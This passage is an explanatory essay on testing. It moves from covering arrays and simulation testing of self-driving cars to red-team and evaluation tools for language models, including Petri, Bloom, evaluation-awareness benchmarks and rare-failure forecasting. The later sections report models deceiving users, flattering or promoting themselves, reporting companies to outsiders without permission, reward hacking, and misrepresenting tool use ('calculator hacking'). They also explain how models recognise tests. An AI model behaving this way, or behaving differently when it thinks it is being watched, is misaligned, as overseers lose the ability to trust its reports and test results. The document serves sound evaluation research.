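| Test | Time | Road | Pedestrian |
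|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | None |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crossing |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Crossing |
| 4 | Night | Wet | None |

These tests include a wet road at night, a pedestrian at night and a pedestrian on a wet road. They never include a pedestrian on a wet road at night, so software that fails only when all three occur together would pass.

The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 full combinations. They form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairwise combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of these, so the tester needs at least 720/45 = 16 tests.

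Sixteen tests would be enough only if no pair of values appeared twice, which is possible for up to five such factors but not for ten. The smallest array for ten factors in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) has 24 tests. Östergård and Stevens (2019) showed in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that seven such factors need 21, so the minimum for ten is between 21 and 24. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the minimum size is generally unknown except when t is 2 and every factor has two values.

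If the tester picked 24 tests at random, giving each value an equal chance, they would miss about 153 of the 720 pairs on average. They would need about 150 random tests for a 95% chance of covering every pair. The 24-test array can also include two more factors without adding tests.

Larger combinations need more tests. This table gives the smallest arrays for ten four-valued factors that Colbourn and colleagues list:

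| Factors combined | Combinations of values to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 11,197 |

Even the largest of these arrays has only about 1% as many tests as there are full combinations.

Some of the listed combinations may be impossible, such as heavy snow at 35°C. Deleting a test that contains an impossible pair can leave gaps, because the test also covers 44 other pairs, some of which may appear in no other test. The program that builds the array therefore needs the forbidden combinations in advance, just as the census generator needed its 73 rules.

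### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Whether an array of pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must hold at once for the system to fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. This failure requires only two conditions together, so any array that covers all pairs of settings will expose it.

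Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it detected over 80% of two types of flaw but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface.

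NIST, where Kuhn works, now calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Our Research Program* puts the maximum at six factors across thousands of failure reports. If that limit holds, a tester with ten four-valued factors could find nearly every failure with the 11,197 tests in the table's last row.

The evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed and described well enough to classify. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail. Failures that need many conditions also occur less often, so fewer people report them. If users encountered every value of the ten factors equally often, a failure that needs two conditions would occur once in 16 uses, and one that needs eight would occur once in 65,536. A program could have many flaws that need eight conditions without any appearing in the bug database.

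One way around this is to test a small system exhaustively and check how many of its faults a covering array would have found. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in multiple studies, arrays covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing did, but adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. An earlier NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data from six studies "certainly not conclusive".

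Tests can miss even a failure with a single cause if nobody lists the value that triggers it. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket had a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4. An array built from Ariane 4's recorded speeds could have covered every combination of them without exposing the fault, because the tester would have had to extrapolate to higher speeds.

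Continuous quantities raise a similar problem, since the tester has to divide them into ranges and assume that the software handles every value in a range the same way. The method is also poorly suited to finding some failures, such as those that depend on the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events locked up critical processes.

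### Covering arrays for neural networks

The interaction rule comes from conventional software, where a fault often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. A neural network's output can depend on thousands of inputs at once, so there is less reason to expect a limit of six. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing image-recognition and similar systems, says the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. It also notes that existing uses of covering arrays in deep learning aim for varied tests and don't predict how interactions affect the model.

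Researchers have to decide what to combine. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes LV-CIT, a method for testing systems that give one image several labels. Its tests cover every combination of a chosen number of label values, such as a picture with a dog and no bicycle. DeepCT covers combinations of activity among the network's own neurons, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, cites evidence that covering more neuron activity does not necessarily find more defects. It therefore evaluates a set of tests by the failures they expose.

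*M³-Test* also points out that what covering all pairs guarantees depends on how the tester defines the factors. Suppose a tester can alter an image in five ways at four strengths, and alter the question in five ways at four strengths. If the image alteration is one factor with 20 values and the question alteration is another, covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, 25 tests are enough, but they may not include, for example, a heavily blurred image with a badly misspelled question.

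Covering arrays can also guide how a generator creates records. A variational autoencoder normally creates them by picking random points in its latent space, its internal map of the data. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning*, Khadka, Chandrasekaran and Lei (2026) instead picked points that systematically combine values along a few of the map's dimensions. Models trained on the resulting records performed as well as models trained on randomly generated ones, but needed fewer records. This result does not show whether the generated combinations are possible.

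### Turning test failures into a failure rate

A set of tests that concentrates on rare cases will contain far more failures than ordinary use. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each test according to how common its case really is:

failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × pᵢ / qᵢ

Here n is the number of tests, fᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed, pᵢ is the real probability of test i's case, and qᵢ is that case's share of the tests.

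For example, a company might run 1,000 simulated tests in which a pedestrian crosses the road normally and another 1,000 in which the pedestrian stops halfway:

| Case | Share of real crossings (p) | Share of tests (q) | Weight (p/q) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses normally | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1 |
| Stops halfway | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 200 |

The software failed in 201 of the 2,000 tests, or about 10%. The weighted rate is (1 × 1.998 + 200 × 0.002) / 2,000, or about 0.12%. In 2,000 crossings drawn at their real rates, only about two pedestrians would stop halfway, too few to show how badly the software handles them.

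The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of real-world probabilities behind them. If 1% of pedestrians stop halfway, the same test results give a failure rate of about 0.3%. If nobody has any idea how many do, the rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the company has a list of failures to fix but cannot estimate how often they will happen. Rare-event sampling of heatwaves avoids this problem because the climate model supplies the probabilities, though they may be wrong.

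A generator's own output cannot supply p, because the failure rate would then depend on the generator's assumptions. Real records can at least set an upper limit on p. If none of 1,000 recorded pedestrians stopped halfway, the rule of three limits the true share who do to about 0.3%, which keeps the overall failure rate in this example below about 0.16%.

### Waymo's simulated elephant

Testing self-driving cars exhaustively on real roads is costly, impractical and dangerous, as Ničković (2026) writes in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*. Engineers therefore describe scenarios at four levels and run them in simulation. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian hesitating in the road. An abstract scenario expresses that description in a formal language, a logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value.

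In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced a simulator that can build such scenes from a written request. Most driving simulators learn only from the developer's own road data, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo adapted its simulator from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large collection of videos. Those videos give the simulator information about events "never directly observed by our fleet", much as pretraining gives a language model information that the clinic's file lacks.

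Engineers can control the simulator by describing a scene in words, rearranging the roads and other traffic, or changing how the car drives in a recorded trip. The published clips include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and an elephant. The simulator also generates matching readings from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

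The clips show that the simulator can produce these scenes on request. Waymo's announcement claims high realism and "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but gives no measurements to support either. It doesn't compare simulated sensor readings with real ones or report how often the driving software failed in these scenes. It also doesn't report whether any failure also occurred with a real car, or whether the simulations made the cars safer.

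Some of these measurements would be fairly easy for ordinary scenes. Waymo could simulate a recorded trip and compare the result with what the sensors recorded. It has no lidar recording of its own to compare with a simulated elephant, because its fleet has never met one. Genie 3 learned from flat video, and Waymo trained it further to generate lidar readings from that knowledge. The accuracy of the elephant's readings therefore depends on whether video and lidar are related in the same way for elephants as for the objects in Waymo's records. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, which it says gives the greatest realism. A camera recorded the original scene, but the model still has to generate the lidar readings.

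The fleet's mileage does limit how common such events can be. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. If they never encountered an elephant, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one encounter per 67 million miles, at least for similar roads and conditions. That limit may not hold in the new places where Waymo plans to expand.

### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

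One way to check a simulator is to repeat its predicted failures with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, a 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test track in California, then simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated.

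The scenario varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting to cross (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe. The researchers had no real probabilities with which to weight the cases, and the program made every value within each range equally likely, so the 2% does not estimate how often the car would endanger real pedestrians.

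They chose seven cases to repeat on the track, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian. The marginal cases were safe in simulation but close to unsafe ones.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures carried over in five of eight runs (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The cases that were safe in simulation stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). So the simulator helped the researchers find dangerous cases, but there were few runs. Even if the eight runs of simulated failures were independent, the true carry-over rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 92%, and all eight came from only two cases.

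The 93.3% should also be read with caution, since two-thirds of those runs repeated marginal cases. For the clearly safe cases, no failures in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. Nearly 1,270 of the simulated cases counted as safe. If only 2% of them were unsafe on the track, that would be about 25 dangerous cases, more than the 16 or so simulated failures that would also be unsafe there. A company that repeated only the simulated failures would miss those 25.

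A simulated failure can also recur in a physical test for a different reason. In two runs of the same case, the car came too close to the pedestrian dummy. Fremont and colleagues attribute one failure to the software not detecting the dummy for at least a second, and the other to the software switching between yielding and overtaking. Fixing the cause of the simulated failure might therefore not have prevented both.

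Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and track by simulating four of the track runs again with the timings and distances recorded during those runs. At their worst points, the real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

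Track tests are too slow to replace simulation. Eight people took half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to complete about 25 runs. At that pace, one run of each of the 1,294 cases would take 26 full days after the set-up, for a scenario with only three varying factors. The equipment also made it harder to reproduce another group of unsafe cases, in which there was a long delay before the pedestrian started. Testers can't produce events such as tornadoes on a track, so the events for which a simulator is most useful are also the hardest to verify.

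### Factors that nobody listed

Repeated track runs of the same case differed widely. In four runs of one case that had failed in simulation, the outcome ranged from a collision to a gap of more than six metres. In five runs of a marginal case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Part of the variation came from the three listed factors, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But two unlisted factors, small errors in the car's starting position and timing differences in its computer, could also have changed the result. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same case five times with identical settings, the car still took slightly different paths.

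A covering array doesn't guarantee coverage of unlisted factors like these. The 24-test array has room for twelve factors, so testers can add one they suspect matters without running more tests, but they have to think of it first. Repeating each test lets unlisted factors vary, but only as much as they do at the test site, so repeats on a dry track in California will never include black ice.

On public roads, every factor varies at its real rate, including factors nobody has thought of, but a company may need to drive millions of miles to meet a rare combination once. Free sampling from a generator is faster and can produce a case that no tester would have listed, although GANs and language models tend to produce too few rare cases.

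## Red-team and evaluation sets for language models

A red-team set is a collection of inputs that testers write to provoke failures in a system before users encounter those failures. For a language model, each input is a conversation, and the model may have tools, such as web search or access to files. Conversations vary in many more ways than road crossings, so the testers first have to decide which differences to treat as factors.

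### A grid for a cooking assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its cooking assistant ever gives unsafe advice. It chooses five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Subject of harm | Allergies, undercooked food, spoiled leftovers, burns |
| User's situation | Home cook, parent of a baby, restaurant worker |
| Language | English, Spanish, Welsh |
| Tools available | None, web search, grocery ordering |
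| Length | One message, ten messages |

The table allows 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations. Some users also send photos of their food, but the table has no row for photos, so no test will include one. The longest conversation has ten messages, so the tests also can't show what happens after a hundred.

The company then removes impossible combinations. It rules out 48 because grocery ordering works only in English, and another eight because somebody assumes that restaurant workers never use the ordering tool, which leaves 160. If a few restaurant workers do use it, the second rule has removed eight real combinations. With many more factors, the company would need a covering array, which would leave out most of the larger combinations.

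Next, a language model writes five conversations for each combination, or 800 in all. It may not follow every request, so a conversation that starts in Welsh may continue in English. Each request also fixes only five things about the conversation. Because language models tend to repeat typical answers, every allergy case could be about peanuts and none about sesame, even though every combination has its five cases.

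A second model discards conversations that look unrealistic. Suppose it reads Welsh poorly and wrongly discards 60% of the Welsh ones. The chance that a combination loses all five of its conversations is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so about four of the 48 Welsh combinations would end up empty. The company can find these gaps by counting the conversations left in each combination, but that count would not reveal that photos or sesame are missing.

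Finally, the assistant responds to each case and a judge, usually another language model, marks the responses. A failure can be missing from the results even if the right case is in the set. If the assistant gives unsafe advice in 1% of its responses to a case, testing a single response will miss the problem 99% of the time. The judge can also miss a failure. Honey can make babies seriously ill, and a judge without that information will approve a honey porridge recipe for a six-month-old.

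### Two tools that generate the tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released two open-source tools that automate most of these steps. *Petri* (2025) describes the first. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and what to test in it. In one seed, the model under test advises a wealth-management firm and learns from a file that its instructions will change tomorrow to favour high-risk investments. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation by playing the user and making up the tools and their results. A judge model then scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as how far the tested model deceived the user.

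*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that instead starts from a single behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model analyses a description of the behaviour and generates scenarios that might provoke it. Each scenario specifies the situation, the user, the environment (including any tools), and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model under test). Researchers can also set the number of turns and how much the scenarios differ.

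| | Petri | Petri 2.0 | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | October 2025 | January 2026 | December 2025 |
| Starting point | 111 seeds | 181 seeds | Description of one behaviour |
| Conversations per tested model | 555 | 362 | 300 per behaviour |
| Judge models | 5 | 3 | 1 |

These numbers come from the developers' published tests. Petri 2.0 has more seeds but fewer conversations because the developers used two auditor models instead of five. A set can have fewer distinct scenarios than conversations. At Bloom's diversity setting of 0.2, for example, a set of 50 conversations contains ten scenarios and four slight variations of each.

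Anthropic has since released a third version of Petri, which incorporates Bloom, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds, about as many as in January.

Neither tool starts from a grid of possible combinations, so nobody can calculate what share of them its tests cover. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises seed writers to brainstorm widely and to draw on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. In 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on a person's idea. So a person has to think of the seed, and a generator like this can then fill in the combinations around it.

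The choice of generator also affects which cases appear. Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write questions that would test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. They also had several models play the user in the same scenarios with a version of Claude instructed to become steadily more cheerful. When GPT-5 played the user, this version scored only about one point higher than ordinary Claude on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points when other models played the user. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely present.

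The scores can't serve as failure rates. Anthropic warns that their absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke a behaviour, a number that is "largely arbitrary". Importance weighting could correct for this only if somebody knew how often each scenario occurs in real use.

### Judges that may share the generator's mistakes

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge by scoring 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, and 0.75 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second best. With only 40 conversations, a 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. The 0.86 may also overstate the agreement, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes.

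A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the judge counts failures correctly. A judge that scored every conversation two points too low would produce the same ranking, but fewer conversations would reach the seven out of ten that Bloom counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found the best agreement on the low and high ones. The few large disagreements involved borderline behaviour or conversations full of technical jargon. The judge could therefore make errors more often on a set that concentrates on unusual specialist cases than it did on these 40 conversations.

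Scores also vary between judges, and when the same judge scores a conversation twice. When Anthropic had the same model score Petri conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. This is partly because people also disagree about the right answer. Some of Petri's scenarios test whether a model that discovers wrongdoing at a company will report it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current models but accepts that it could sometimes prevent serious harm. The right answer is clearer when the company has done nothing wrong, but some models still tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets.

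If the same model writes the cases and judges the responses, one gap in its knowledge can affect both. A model that hasn't learned that honey is dangerous for babies is unlikely to write a case about it and will also miss the mistake if the cooking assistant makes it. In Bloom's published comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 generated the scenarios, simulated the users and judged the results.

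The argument for shared bias is stronger than the measured evidence. Anthropic found that GPT-5 gave the OpenAI models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini better scores than other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about other models. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias towards a judge's own family. Using judges from several companies would reduce such bias but would not reveal a danger that none of the judges can detect.

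Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on ten models with known faults, made by instructing Claude to, for example, flatter users or promote itself. Bloom scored nine of the ten clearly higher than ordinary Claude. The exception was the self-promoting model, because ordinary Claude promoted itself about as often. These results are good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour that somebody has described to it, but not that it would find a fault nobody had described.

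### Tests that look like tests

An invented conversation can differ from a real one in many small ways. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some conversations had dates from before the tested model's training ended, so they could not have been live.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse, for instance because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

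*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and was asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

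These scores depend partly on how the researchers measured them. Every model rated conversations as more like real use when Claude had written the replies, whatever the user had asked. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations. Using the same questions for every model, as earlier work did, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

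OpenAI found a much larger gap with its own tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, many of them from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The model seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

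Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially in open models. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have detected it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier separated test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each.

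To make the tests more realistic, Petri 2.0 added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and its developers rewrote the older seeds. According to Anthropic, the two changes together reduced signs that Claude models had noticed the test by a median of 47.3%. But the rewritten seeds often placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material, and some models never noticed it. This may be why their scores for taking drastic action on their own initiative fell.

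Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. The share of its coding tests that passed for real work rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tests looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. Its rate did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests seem to have produced about the same result, at least for this behaviour.

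Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs the tested model inside the real software of a coding assistant, such as Claude Code. But the auditor makes up the results of most tool calls, so the model could in principle notice something wrong with them.

More realistic software does not hide a test if the task itself reveals it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built more realistic software for its own tests and reports that models could then no longer reliably tell real tasks run in that software from real use. When asked, the models could still pick out the tests of harmful behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that this may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice. So the cases that are missing from real records are also the easiest to recognise as tests.

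### Forecasting failures from a small test

Even a realistic set contains far fewer prompts than a popular model receives in a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the cooking assistant gives unsafe advice in 2 of 1,000 responses to the same prompt, the estimate is 0.2%. A prompt can therefore help estimate risk even if its first response is safe.

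Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For the prompt that ranks highest among n, the share is about 1/n, which gives

score = −(ln n + b) / a

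(The paper prints a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the previous line.) Because a is negative, the score rises with n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, or 10^−3, and the worst of the 1,000 has 1%, or 10^−2. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the forecasts are:

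| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 26% |

If all the prompts follow this pattern, a test with one response to each of the 1,000 has about a 5% chance of showing any failure. With 100,000 prompts, the company should expect about seven failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

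| What they forecast | Highest ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A few very poor forecasts raise the average error to 1.7, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. That share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is an advantage in safety testing, where an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate.

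Most of these results measure the probability of one specific sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating many responses. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any response that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing such a response.

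### Why the forecast cannot cover a new kind of prompt

The method assumes that test prompts and prompts in real use come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts from a single instruction, and the researchers split them at random into small "test" sets and large "deployment" sets. The accuracy figures therefore measure only how well the method handles more prompts from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the two distributions differ.

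Suppose the cooking company drew its 1,000 test prompts from conversations that took place before it added the grocery-ordering tool. After the launch, 1% of prompts use the tool, and half of those lead to an unsafe order. That is about 500 failures in 100,000 prompts, compared with a forecast of seven. The ten highest test scores would have been the same if the tool had been perfectly safe, so fitting the line better could not have revealed the problem. For the same reason, the river-flood forecast could not cover a dam failure.

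The company could write its own prompts about the tool and find that half of them fail. But it could not use that result to forecast failures in real use without knowing how common such prompts will be.

OpenAI's deployment simulation shows how much old prompts can worsen a forecast when the change is smaller. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with one GPT-5 model, removed the last response and had the next model write a new one. They used the share of new responses that showed a problem as their forecast for the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over four releases.

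For problems whose rate later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of problem where OpenAI also had a traditional set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But the simulation's predictions of the exact rates for GPT-5.4 were overall no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

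Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error, most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, rather than from the old prompts. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

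Forecasts from much older prompts were less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent conversations.

These results come from successive models that people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against taking them as evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do. They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. More conversations would help with that failure, but not with one that requires a tool that didn't exist when the conversations took place.

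Replaying real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But the method is realistic because it reuses prompts that people have already sent. A tester who wants a new kind of prompt has to invent it, and the model may then recognise the test.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast while people are using the model, when prompts of the new kind are available. For the cooking company, the first 1,000 prompts after launch would include about ten uses of the grocery tool, about five of which would produce unsafe orders for real customers.
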